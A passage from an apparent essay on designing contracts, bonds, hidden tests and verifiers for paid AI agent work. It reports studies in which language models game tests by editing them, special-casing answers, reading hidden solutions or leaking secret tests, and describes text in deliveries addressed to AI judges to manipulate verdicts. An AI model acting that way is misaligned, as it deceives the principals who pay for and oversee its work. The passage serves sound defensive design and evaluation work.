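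Finding one wrong row doesn't prove that the file is bad, however. Suppose the principal accepts up to 1 per cent of wrong values. If the verifier rejects a file for a single wrong row in a sample of 200, it will reject honest work with exactly 1 per cent wrong about 87 per cent of the time. A larger sample with some tolerance takes more checking but distinguishes acceptable files from bad ones much better. If the verifier checks 2,000 rows and rejects the file when more than 30 are wrong, it will reject a file with 2 per cent wrong about 94 per cent of the time and one with 1 per cent wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. The contract could also let the agent mark a limited number of rows as unconvertible instead of guessing.

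The agent must not be able to predict the sample, or it could do only those rows properly. Sharma specifies a method for choosing which contracts to check, which would also work for rows. Before delivery, the principal picks a secret random number and commits to it. The agent then submits the hash of its file, and the secret number and the hash together determine the sample. Because the agent doesn't know the secret number, it can't adjust its file to get a favourable sample. The principal can't pick the rows either, since it committed to its number before seeing the file. Like the rest of Sharma's scheme, this method exists only as a specification.

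The check also needs a correct answer to compare with, but two honest converters may read a damaged date differently. Sharma warns that an honest operator using a language model could fail a test that reruns the job and compares the outputs, because the second run may differ for ordinary reasons. A dishonest operator could blame real errors on the same variation. The contract therefore has to specify in advance which differences count as errors.

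### Evidence that current models game tests

Language models have found many similar shortcuts in experiments. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In some versions they changed one expected answer, and in others they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed, so any pass meant that the model had disobeyed.

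On tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the versions with one expected answer changed and 54 per cent of the versions with conflicting tests. On short contest problems with one expected answer changed, it passed only 2.9 per cent. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory checks both succeeded. Other models edited the tests, or counted how often a test had called their program and changed the answer on the second call.

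Newer models still cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ImpossibleBench, and all four cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of cheating tests, the same models cheated at most 2 per cent of the time. A model's cheating rate evidently depends on the test, so a principal can't look up a single rate before delegating work to it.

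In their own experiment, Roth and colleagues gave an agent 89 command-line tasks and left a folder containing the solution and the tests within its reach. Software recorded whether the agent opened the files. The table shows how often it did under different instructions.

| Model | No instruction | General warning against unintended shortcuts | Told not to open solutions or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
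| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |

Naming the forbidden shortcut worked much better than a general warning, but a principal can name only the shortcuts it has thought of. An agent can also read even a specific ban too literally. When Roth and colleagues told GLM-5.2 not to read the contents of the folder, it reasoned in one run that it could still execute the programs inside.

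Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used AI judges to look for cheating in successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. They found cheating in 73 per cent of the tasks they compared for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 68 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for the later models were 11 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the cheating was copying the finished repair from the project's version history. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better behaviour, because the later models may have had less access to the history or the internet.

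Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. If a programmed penalty had used the same tests, the operator of Fable 5.1, the more honest model, would have lost its bond on jobs that Fable 5's operator got paid for.

*CheatBench* (2026) measured cheating outside programming, in tasks where the researchers had planted clues to the answer. GPT-5 cheated in 95 per cent of tasks that involved working out where a photograph was taken, 95 per cent of creative writing tasks and 100 per cent of prime factorisation tasks. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0, 53 and 60 per cent. Three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, found more of the planted clues than these two did and acted on more of those they found. This makes it hard to conclude from the SWE-bench Pro results that the problem is going away.

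Cheating can also mislead a principal about what an agent can do. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. Roth and colleagues cite reports from July 2026 that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

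### What cheating in evaluations shows about paid work

These results show that models can find gaps that a test's author missed, and that they often use them without being told to. They don't show how often an agent would cheat on an ordinary paid job, because every task in ImpossibleBench was impossible to pass honestly and other researchers deliberately left answers where models could find them. None of these experiments put an operator's bond at stake. A bond might lead operators to supervise their agents more closely, or to care less about how the agents pass.

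Some behavior that researchers count as cheating might be acceptable in a real job. After one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. A principal who wanted only a working program might not object.

The operator's instructions strongly affect how often an agent cheats. In ImpossibleBench, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on contest problems with conflicting tests from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects cheating rates. A principal can put such instructions in the task description, but the operator can add its own, so the principal still needs a test that works when the agent is trying to beat it.

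### Hidden tests

An agent can't write special answers for a test it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero.

Putting a hash of the hidden test in the contract stops the principal from replacing the test with a harsher one after signing. The hash doesn't reveal the test, because in practice nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. After delivery, the principal gives the test to the verifier, who recomputes the hash. If it matches the one in the contract, the test hasn't changed since signing. A short test needs a long random string added before hashing, because the operator could otherwise guess likely tests, hash each one and look for a match. Sharma's contracts also use a hash to fix the test, but the task description includes the test's web address, so they would need an extra rule to keep the test hidden.

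In ImpossibleBench, hiding tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Agents often use tests to work out what the instructions mean and to find their own mistakes. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored those scores. This worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop models from writing special answers for the tests they could read.

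The principal can instead show the agent some tests and hide others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement for 30 programming jobs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while the hidden tests might check both in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, and for every job a reference program passed both sets. This is a useful standard for a contract because it lets the principal show that honest work can pass.

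The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. The coding agent Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. This gap tended to be larger for larger jobs, although job size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models did almost as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. An operator who secretly used a cheaper model could therefore pass the visible tests and keep the savings.

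A program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may contain ordinary mistakes, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap between the two results reward hacking. Some cases were clearly deliberate, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers. The principal needs the hidden tests in either case, because without them it would pay for a program that doesn't work.

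A hidden test is useful only if the agent cannot read it. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, a patch removed the protected test from the project's version history. The recorded exploit then failed, but a copy of the test remained elsewhere on the system, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the researchers deleted that copy, none of four further attempts accessed the test, and one passed legitimately.

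The principal should let fresh agents attack the test before any money depends on it, and confirm that honest work still passes. Luo and colleagues cite a project that found that 16 per cent of 1,968 benchmark tasks could be exploited using only the task description. On one benchmark, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the success rate of attacks from 62 per cent to zero. Preparing a test this way costs money, and so does replacing it. If the principal reuses a hidden test after revealing it, an operator from the first job already knows the answers.

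Feedback during the job can also reveal the answer to a test. In another case that Luo and colleagues describe, the agent learned the first six characters of the correct answer, then invented a number that made its calculation produce those characters, and passed. Limiting the number of attempts helps a little. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on conflicting tests from 33 to 38 per cent, though it also raised the average honest pass rate from 80 to 83 per cent.

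### Splitting a job into parts that someone can check

When a job is too large or vague for one test, Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing it repeatedly, as described earlier, until an available method, such as a software test or a formal proof, can check each part. They call this "contract-first decomposition". A request to improve an online shop, for example, could become separate contracts for speeding up a page, correcting a tax calculation and rewriting product descriptions. The first two have measurable results, and the principal could ask a person to judge the third.

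This adds overhead, since every part needs its own negotiation, contract and verification. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, routine, low-risk tasks this overhead can exceed the value of the work, and they suggest having such tasks done directly, without an elaborate contract.

The principal also needs a final test of the assembled work, and some of the payment should depend on it. SpecBench's visible tests checked features one at a time, and programs that passed them often failed when the features had to work together. A principal that checks only the parts may pay for all of them and still have an online shop that can't take an order. With several operators, the contract also has to assign responsibility for integration, because each operator could truthfully say that its own part passed. Contract-first decomposition is still a proposal, and SpecBench offers only indirect evidence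 of how it would perform, because the experiments gave each whole program to one agent.

### Pass marks and deadlines

Even with a good measure, the payment rule can encourage bad behavior. Suppose the agent has correctly converted 989,000 of the 1,000,000 rows and needs 990,000 to pass. If it fails, the operator loses the 180 USDC price and possibly the 18 USDC bond. Inventing 1,000 rows could therefore be worth 198 USDC.

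A graded penalty reduces the incentive to cheat near the pass mark. If the contract deducts 2 USDC for every 1,000 rows below the target, inventing 1,000 rows gains the operator only 2 USDC. An operator that can't reach 99 per cent also has a reason to keep improving the file. But an operator that is 90,000 rows short would still save 180 USDC by inventing them all, so the random check is still necessary. Grading also makes little sense if the principal can't use an incomplete file.

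ERC-8183 and Sharma's contracts allow only a pass or a fail, so a graded penalty would need a new payment rule. A principal can approximate a graded penalty by splitting the job into ten contracts, each covering a batch of 100,000 rows. The operator would then lose a tenth of the money for each failed batch, although each batch would still have its own pass mark.

A deadline can make it more profitable to deliver poor work on time than good work late. Under Sharma's rules, missing the deadline costs the agent's side about as much as failing the test. If 20,000 difficult rows remain when time runs out, and finishing them would take another five hours, an operator that delivers late loses the price and, on the harsher reading of the rules, its 18 USDC bond. If it instead invents the rows and delivers on time, a random check of 50 rows that fails the file for any invented value will catch it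 64 per cent of the time. When the file passes, the operator receives 180 USDC. On average, inventing the rows leaves it about 54 USDC ahead, while delivering late means a certain loss of 18 USDC.

Even with a sample of 200, the operator loses about 14.5 USDC on average by inventing the rows, which is still better than losing 18. As long as being late costs as much as being caught, the operator loses nothing by trying to get bad work past the test.

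The principal can fix this by charging less for lateness than for failure. With a late fee of 3 USDC an hour and another 5 USDC of computing costs, the operator keeps 160 USDC if it finishes properly, compared with an expected 54 USDC if it invents the rows. The late fee works only alongside the random check, because if the only test were of format, the operator could invent the rows and keep all 180 USDC.

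An agent may also need a way to stop when the test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human intervention. On the software repairs with conflicting tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and that of another OpenAI model, o3, from 49 to 12 per cent. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A contract could similarly let the agent or its operator report a contradiction and keep the bond while someone reviews the test. Without the review, an operator could claim a contradiction whenever a job became unprofitable.

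### Human judgement for what tests can't measure

Tomašev and colleagues give a "compelling logo" as an example of a highly subjective task. A program can check the file type and dimensions, but a person has to decide whether the logo is good, usually over several rounds of feedback. Open-ended research is also hard to test. They suggest giving such work to agents with a strong record of trust, or paying for close oversight.

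Turning a judgment of taste into a score can bring back the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described. If a research contract rewards the number of citations, the agent has a reason to add weak ones. A human judge can apply written criteria more flexibly, and Sharma's contracts can fix those criteria by hash before work starts. The agent's side then knows that the criteria won't change, but can't be sure how the judge will apply them.

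Human judgement is slow, and careful people disagree. In Luo and colleagues' paper, two of the authors independently judged whether 39 successful attempts had really earned their pass. They agreed on 34, and the same person was the harsher judge in the other five. If a whole bond depended on one opinion, the choice of judge could decide who got the money. AI reviewers are cheaper, but in ImpossibleBench they caught only 42 to 65 per cent of the cheating in the larger software tasks. They sometimes missed cheating because they accepted a plausible excuse from the agent.

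Where judgement is this uncertain, a principal can pay a fixed fee, require little or no bond, and let the judge's opinion affect future hiring. In the data transformation, the bond could depend on the row count, the format and the random check. A person could separately review whether the agent's notes explain how it treated ambiguous records, and ask for a revision if the notes are unclear.

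## Choosing who checks the work

An acceptance test protects the principal only if somebody runs it and reports the result honestly. In the data transformation contract, one signed verdict determines who gets 180 USDC, but the fund that pays for checking holds only 0.50 USDC. At that price, a verifier may have little reason to check carefully and may be tempted by bribes.

### What each kind of check establishes

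ERC-8183 allows the principal to verify the work itself. This is often the cheapest option because the principal charges no fee, and it also knows what it wanted. But it may not be able to spot mistakes in work it had to hire an agent to do, and a principal that can keep rejected files gains by rejecting good work. Sharma therefore doesn't accept a verdict from either party to the contract.

A third-party verifier avoids this conflict if it is really independent. Its verdict establishes only that the file passed the agreed test, which may not detect every fault. Sharma requires the verdict to include hashes of the delivery, the test and the results. Anyone with the same files can then rerun the test and, if the verifier lied, show it. Virtuals Protocol already uses third-party checking. Mao and colleagues describe its specialised evaluator agents, which judge deliverables before the money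 leaves escrow.

Someone can also repeat the whole job from the same input and compare the results. This needs no separate test, but it takes about as much work as the job did, and two runs of the same faulty method can produce the same wrong answer. If the results differ, a technique called bisection reduces the arbiter's work. The two sides compare hashes of their work at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they differ, and so on. In a computation of a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first step they disagree on, and the arbiter reruns only that step. Whoever raises the dispute must still run the whole computation first to find out that the results differ.

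Both methods need honest runs to produce the same output, but language models often don't. They usually generate each word partly at random. Even without this randomness, a chip may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change the text. Suppose two honest runs agree on 97 per cent of rows on average, and a cheaper model agrees with an honest run on 95 per cent. If both figures have a standard deviation of one percentage point, a pass mark of 96 per cent fails about 16 per cent of the honest work and passes about 16 per cent of the cheaper model's work. Moving the mark reduces one error but increases the other, so no tolerance fixed in the contract can separate the two groups. Comparing the rows with the source records avoids this problem.

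Secure hardware can show how an operator produced the work. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area where the machine's owner can't alter it. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the program. This could catch an operator that promised an expensive model and ran a cheap one, and it would cost much less than repeating the job. But an operator that rents its model over the internet needs the model's provider to supply the attestation. An operator that owns the machine can also attack the chip physically. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers.

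A cryptographic proof can show which model ran, with no need to trust a chip maker. Checking the proof is quick, but producing one for a large language model still takes far more computing than running the model, which rules out this method for most jobs.

Neither an attestation nor a proof shows that the output is useful. If the agreed model reads 03/04/2025 as 3 April when the records mean 4 March, the proof is still valid even though every such date is wrong. These methods may be more useful when applied to the acceptance test, which is usually a much smaller program. The verifier then can't misreport the test's result, although the test itself may still be poor.

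### How much a check can cost

Sharma divides checks into three groups by their cost as a share of the job's price. If a check costs a small fraction of one per cent, the verifier can check every delivery, and the bond only has to cover the principal's loss. At around one per cent, checking a random sample is efficient, but keeping fraud rare requires a bond close to the job's price. Above roughly 10 per cent, no operator would rationally post a bond large enough to make checking worthwhile for outsiders, so the contract cannot rely on outsiders to check.

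According to Sharma, these boundaries follow from the formula for the size of the bond, but that formula alone can't produce them because it doesn't include the cost of checking. One way to reconstruct them is to calculate when an outsider paid only for finding bad work would break even. If a check costs $k$ and a share $r$ of deliveries is bad, the outsider needs a reward of at least $k/r$ per discovery, which comes out of the bond. The table applies this to the 180 USDC job when 1 per cent of deliveries are bad.

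| Cost of one check | Share of the price | Smallest bond that could fund the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 USDC | 0.28% | 50 USDC |
| 1.80 USDC | 1% | 180 USDC |
| 18.00 USDC | 10% | 1,800 USDC |

The bond in the second row equals the price, and the bond in the third is one that no sensible operator would post, which fits Sharma's description. But the boundaries depend on how common bad work is. If 10 per cent of deliveries were bad, the 18 USDC check would need a bond of only 180 USDC. Even the cheapest check in the table needs a bond larger than the 18 USDC in the example contract, so outsiders would have no reason to check work done under that contract while fraud was rare.

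The calculation is different for a principal that pays a verifier directly. Suppose a bad file would cost the principal 1,000 USDC. Paying 18 USDC to check each delivery is then worthwhile if it catches a bad file at least once in 55 jobs. A check that costs 10 per cent of the price can therefore be worth buying for the principal, even though it is too expensive for speculative outsiders.

### AI judges

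A language model can judge work that ordinary software can't test, and it costs less than a person. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a network that splits an AI system's written reasoning into small pieces and sends each to software, language models or human experts. They put the cost of each check at up to 1 cent for software, 1 to 10 cents for a language model and 1 to 10 dollars for a person. They assume that software never errs, that language models err about 5 per cent of the time, and that people err about 30 per cent of the time.

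Language models did much worse in an earlier test. In *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), small models judged 200 worked answers from a dataset with correct labels for each step, and the best single model was right 67.7 per cent of the time. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but this result doesn't support assuming a 5 per cent error rate. Neither do the ImpossibleBench results mentioned earlier, in which AI reviewers missed much of the cheating.

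A judge's error rate on one kind of work is a poor guide to its error rate on another, so a principal has to test the judge on the kind of work it delegates. The principal could collect 100 good deliveries and 100 bad ones, including some from an agent told to fool the judge, and count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. Overall accuracy can mislead because, if 90 per cent of ordinary deliveries are good, a judge that approves everything is 90 per cent accurate without catching any of the bad ones.

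Judges may also favour work from their own model. In a second experiment, GPT-OSS-20B approved its own reasoning 44.4 percentage points more often than that of a small DeepSeek model, while the DeepSeek model approved its own reasoning 11.3 points less often than GPT-OSS-20B's. Both judges preferred the work of GPT-OSS-20B, which is more than ten times larger, so its answers may have been better. Huang and colleagues instead interpret the results as favouritism by GPT-OSS-20B and excessive self-criticism by the DeepSeek model. Under either explanation, hiding which agent produced the work takes little effort and is worth doing.

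Manipulation is harder to prevent because the judge has to read the delivery, and the operator controls what it contains. The delivery can include text addressed to the judge, such as an instruction or a false claim that someone has already approved the work. Mao and colleagues describe this risk wherever one agent's output becomes another's input. Filters can remove some of this text, and developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions found in a file than to its own instructions. Using several models as judges also helps, unless they share the same weakness. A principal can also reduce the risk by letting ordinary software run every check it can and by withholding the agent's explanations from the judge.

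### Bribed and planted verifiers

A verifier can also be competent but dishonest. Mao and colleagues list four ways to corrupt the evaluators in ERC-8183 and on Virtuals Protocol. The direct evidence they list for such attacks on escrow is the two protocols' own documents, so they have identified design weaknesses but no reported thefts yet.

The simplest way to corrupt the check is to bribe the verifier. An operator that has delivered a bad file stands to lose up to 198 USDC, the price plus the bond, so it gains by paying any smaller amount for a pass. Sharma's contract requires no deposit from the verifier, so a dishonest verifier risks only its future fees. Mao and colleagues suggest that verifiers post bonds of their own and that a committee replace the single verifier. If a pass needs four votes out of five, the operator can still offer each of four members up to 49.50 USDC. The committee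 makes bribery unprofitable only if its members expect to lose more than that by accepting, given the chance that nobody finds out.

An attacker can also fill the verifier pool with identities it controls. Suppose a protocol draws five verifiers at random from the pool and needs four votes. An attacker with 10 per cent of the pool controls four or more seats about once in 2,000 draws. With 80 per cent of the pool, it does so in 74 per cent of draws. If registering costs nothing, an attacker can reach 80 per cent by adding 80 Sybil identities to a pool of 20 honest verifiers. Drawing verifiers in proportion to their deposits removes the benefit of splitting into many identities, but it gives a rich attacker more seats.

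A party that runs both the agent and the verifier can collude without paying a bribe. To prevent this, Sharma requires whoever evaluates a verdict to compare the parties' identifiers and ignore any claim by the verifier to be independent. The rule also requires standardising the identifiers first, so that an operator can't pass for someone else by adding a slash to its web address. But it wouldn't catch an operator that registers a second address. Mao and colleagues propose watching for unusual approval patterns, which works better against a verifier that approves everything than against one that judges honestly until its owner submits a bad file. They also suggest secure hardware, but its attestation identifies a program without revealing who owns it.

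In the fourth attack, the attacker replaces the verifier. Transactions on a public blockchain are often visible before they take effect, so an attacker who sees one that assigns a verifier can try to get its own assignment processed first. Naming the verifier in the contract that both sides sign prevents this, because there is no later assignment to intercept. Sharma's contracts can name the verifier, and the settlement service must then reject a verdict signed by anyone else. However, the operator then knows from the start whom to bribe.

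### Paying colluders to report each other

A principal can avoid relying on one verifier by giving the same job to two operators and comparing their files. This fails if the operators agree to skip the work and return the same wrong file. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), Dong and colleagues designed a set of smart contracts to break up such agreements.

Suppose each operator earns a wage $w$ of 180 USDC, spends $c$ = 120 on doing the job properly, and deposits $d$ = 540. If the files differ, an arbiter redoes the job for a fee $ch$ of 400. A cheat loses its deposit, and an honest operator receives that deposit minus the arbiter's fee. The table shows what each operator ends up with, excluding side payments.

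| What happens | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the work | 60 | 60 |
| Both return the same wrong file | 180 | 180 |
| A does the work, B returns the wrong file | 200 | −540 |
| Both return the wrong file, and B reports it | −540 | 200 |

An informal agreement is unstable because, as the third row shows, A earns 200 by breaking it and 180 by keeping it. But the colluders can write a smart contract in which each deposits, say, 1,000 USDC and forfeits it to the other by returning anything except the agreed file. A would then lose far more than it gained by breaking the agreement.

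Dong and colleagues answer with a "traitor's contract", which produces the fourth row. B secretly tells the principal about the plan. It still returns the agreed wrong file, so it doesn't forfeit its deposit with A, but it also gives the principal the correct result. The principal calls the arbiter, and both operators lose the 540 they deposited with the principal. B then collects the reward that the principal has locked in the traitor's contract:

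$$w + 2d - ch = 180 + 1{,}080 - 400 = 860$$

After subtracting its lost deposit and the cost of the work, B has 860 − 540 − 120 = 200 USDC. Reporting earns more than colluding whenever $d$ is larger than $c + ch$, which is 520 here. The principal receives 1,080 from the two deposits and pays 400 to the arbiter and 860 to B, so it gets the correct file for 180, half of what it would have paid two honest operators. B must also deposit the arbiter's fee when it joins, which protects the principal against false reports. Since each operator can expect the other to report, neither has much reason to propose colluding.

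The scheme has demanding conditions. The deposit in this example is three times the price, because the arbiter is expensive. Honest results must match, which excludes much of the work that language models do. The code in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* lets the principal open a traitor's contract only if the colluders' own smart contract exists, so it provides no protection against two operators that enforce their agreement some other way. And if one party secretly owns both operators, it earns 360 USDC by colluding and loses 340 by reporting itself. Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on Ethereum, which showed that the code works and what the fees are, but they didn't test whether real operators would betray each other.

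### Juries paid for agreeing

For subjective work, a protocol can pay a jury to vote. Kleros, a dispute service that has run on Ethereum since 2018, requires jurors to deposit tokens, then takes tokens from those who vote against the majority and gives them to those who vote with it. The protocol has no independent way to check the answer, so it relies on jurors to vote truthfully because each expects the others to do the same.

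The TRUST proposal uses a similar rule to check AI reasoning. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches the right score for a patient's stroke risk despite confusing his age with his weight. Checking only the answer would miss this error. TRUST draws jurors at random, with each juror's chance of selection proportional to its deposit. To prevent copying, each juror submits a hash of its vote and reveals the vote only after all the hashes are in. A piece of reasoning passes if jurors holding about two-thirds of the deposits approve it.

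That threshold can fail a lot of good work. Huang and colleagues consider five human jurors, four of whom must be right. Honest jurors err 30 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of jurors are malicious and always vote wrongly. They calculate that good work passes 84.7 per cent of the time. But with these numbers each juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the chance that at least four of five are right is

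$$5(0.63)^4(0.37) + (0.63)^5 \approx 0.39$$

Their own formula gives the same 39 per cent. If a bond depended on this vote, an honest operator would lose the bond more often than not. Removing the malicious jurors raises the figure only to 53 per cent.

The jurors face penalties too. A juror earns 6 units for voting with the consensus. One who votes against it loses 8 units with a probability that depends on its reputation $r$, a score between 0 and 1:

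$$p_{\text{slash}}(r) = p_{\min} + (p_{\max} - p_{\min})(1 - r)$$

Huang and colleagues first set $p_{\min}$ at 20 per cent and $p_{\max}$ at 50 per cent, but raise the minimum to 35 per cent after finding that these values break a condition of their theorem. Each vote multiplies the juror's reputation by 0.9, then adds 0.1 if the vote agreed with the consensus.

The rule treats disagreement as error, so it can punish the only juror who noticed a subtle fault. Suppose a juror with a perfect reputation finds such a fault and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the others will miss it. If the juror votes to fail the work, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 0.35 × 8, a loss of about 1 unit. If it votes to pass, its expected gain is about 4.2 units. Hiding the votes doesn't remove this incentive, because the juror only has to guess which answer will be popular. If it keeps voting honestly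 on such cases, its reputation falls and its chance of losing money rises. Kleros jurors have the same reason to suppress an unpopular but correct opinion.

Adding judges makes the majority more reliable only if they make different mistakes. If five AI judges each err 5 per cent of the time independently, a simple majority is wrong about once in 860 cases, compared with once in 20 if all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues' guarantees assume independent errors, and they recommend judges from different model families.

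The experiments give limited support for the design. In the 2025 test, TRUST was right 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for a simple majority of models. When the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the votes, the figures fell to 63.4 and 61.4 per cent. TRUST's advantage shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0, although Huang and colleagues claim that it grows with corruption. In their study with 15 doctoral students, software, models and people together did better than people alone, but the study covered only ten mathematics problems. Neither experiment tested how jurors behave when they can lose their own money.

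### When errors are rare

Good enforcement can weaken the incentive to check. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) calls the underlying problem the verifier's dilemma. Miners on blockchains such as Ethereum at the time were supposed to check the programs in each other's blocks, but earned nothing for it. A miner that skipped a check requiring a lot of computation got a head start on the next block. If every miner skipped it, false results could enter the record.

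A paid verifier has a similar temptation to approve everything, because it will seldom be wrong if nearly all work is good. In TRUST, Huang and colleagues estimate that 70 to 85 per cent of reasoning steps are correct. If the consensus is right and the slashing rate is at its highest, a juror who approves everything would earn between 3.0 and 4.5 units per vote. An honest human juror with a 30 per cent error rate would earn 3.0 and would have to do the work. The reputation score wouldn't expose the lazy juror, who would agree with the consensus at least as often as the honest one.

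TrueBit, a protocol for computations that are too expensive to run on a blockchain, deals with this dilemma by planting errors. *A Scalable Verification Solution for Blockchains* (Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner, 2017) describes the design. The party doing the computation prepares a right answer and a wrong one. Occasionally, a random draw it can't predict forces it to submit the wrong one, without a penalty. Any verifier that reports the error wins a jackpot. If one job in 100 contains a forced error and a check costs 0.40 USDC, a jackpot of 40 USDC covers the cost, on average, for a verifier working alone.

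The jackpot rule also discourages Sybil identities. When $k$ verifiers report the same forced error, each receives $J/2^{k-1}$, where $J$ is the full jackpot. A lone verifier that pretends to be two receives two payments of $J/2$, so its total is still $J$. TrueBit launched on Ethereum in 2021, but it was built for programs that give the same output every time, which makes a wrong answer easy to prove.

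Huang and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying difficulty in TRUST and looking for jurors whose approval rate doesn't change as the work gets harder. This may require many planted errors. If 80 per cent of ordinary steps are correct, one step in eight would have to be a planted error to make approving everything pay no better than honest checking. A larger penalty for missing a planted error would reduce that share, and the protocol can apply it with more confidence because the right answer is known in advance. Planted errors also protect jurors who are right but in the minority, since their pay on those steps doesn't depend on the majority.

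For the data transformation, the principal could take a finished file, corrupt 2 per cent of the rows, and send it to the verifier as an ordinary delivery. If one delivery in 20 is corrupted in this way and skipping the check saves 0.40 USDC, a penalty of more than 8 USDC for each corrupted file approved by a verifier that skips the check makes skipping unprofitable. But an honest verifier that samples 50 rows will miss the errors 36 per cent of the time. The principal should therefore penalise the verifier for failing to run the test. It can establish whether the verifier ran the test by rerunning it on the same sample and comparing the results with the hash in the verdict. If the verifier ran the test correctly and still missed the errors, the sample was too small, and the principal needs to pay for a larger one.

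## Setting the size of the bond

A verifier that misses some bad work can still deter cheating if the operator loses enough money each time it is caught. The bond therefore has to grow as the probability of detection falls. This assumes the operator chooses between honest work and cheating by expected profit, which language models did only roughly in the experiments described earlier.

### The deterrence condition

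Let $P$ be the price, $C$ the operator's cost of doing the work properly, and $B$ the bond. Let $E$ be any part of the price that the settlement service pays out before the verifier has ruled. An honest operator earns $P - C$ and gets its bond back. A cheat returns a worthless file and spends nothing on the work. With probability $1 - q$ it receives the full price, and with probability $q$ it keeps only $E$ and loses the bond. On average, the cheat earns

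$$(1-q)P + q(E - B)$$

Honest work pays at least as well when $P - C$ is no smaller than this, which simplifies to

$$q\,\big((P - E) + B\big) \ge C$$

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the cost it avoids. Sharma states this condition in PACT, but a settlement service can't apply it, because only the operator knows $C$ and an operator that wants a small bond has a reason to understate it. Sharma's solution is to assume that no operator would bid for a job that costs more than it pays. Replacing $C$ with $P$ then gives a bond that is always large enough:

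$$B \ge \frac{P(1-q)}{q} + E$$

The table applies both versions to the 180 USDC data transformation, with no early payment.

| Detection probability ($q$) | Smallest bond if the cost is unknown | Smallest bond if the cost is known to be 120 USDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.909 | 18 USDC | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 USDC | 0 |
| 0.5 | 180 USDC | 60 USDC |
| 0.2 | 720 USDC | 420 USDC |

If the job costs the agent 120 USDC, the threat of losing the price is enough alone when $q$ is at least two-thirds. A principal that doesn't know the cost still has to ask for a bond.

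Under PACT, the settlement service rejects any contract whose bond is too small, but it calculates the minimum from the $q$ that the parties declare. Suppose they declare a $q$ of 1 and agree on a bond of 18 USDC, but the test catches only half of all worthless files. A cheat then earns 81 USDC on average, compared with 60 for an honest operator.

The assumption that $C$ is at most $P$ can also fail after signing. In the earlier example, the job turned out to need another 250 USDC of computation. Even if detection were certain, a bond of 70 USDC would be needed to make finishing worthwhile, but the formula gives zero.

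### Money paid before the checking ends

Each dollar the principal pays before the verdict adds a dollar to the required bond. At a $q$ of 0.9, the 180 USDC job needs a bond of 20 USDC if the principal pays everything after the verdict, 110 USDC if it pays half on delivery, and 200 USDC if it pays everything on delivery.

Sharma argues that early payment is rarely worth the extra collateral. The operator is paid sooner by the length of the challenge window, but it has to lock up the extra collateral for the whole job. If the job takes two days and the window lasts an hour, full payment on delivery gives the operator 180 USDC one hour sooner but requires it to lock up another 180 USDC for 49 hours.

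The same problem arises when someone finds a fault after the verifier has passed the work, because by then only the bond is still at risk. Suppose the verifier catches half of all worthless files and later challengers catch another 20 per cent. With a cost of 120 USDC, deterrence requires

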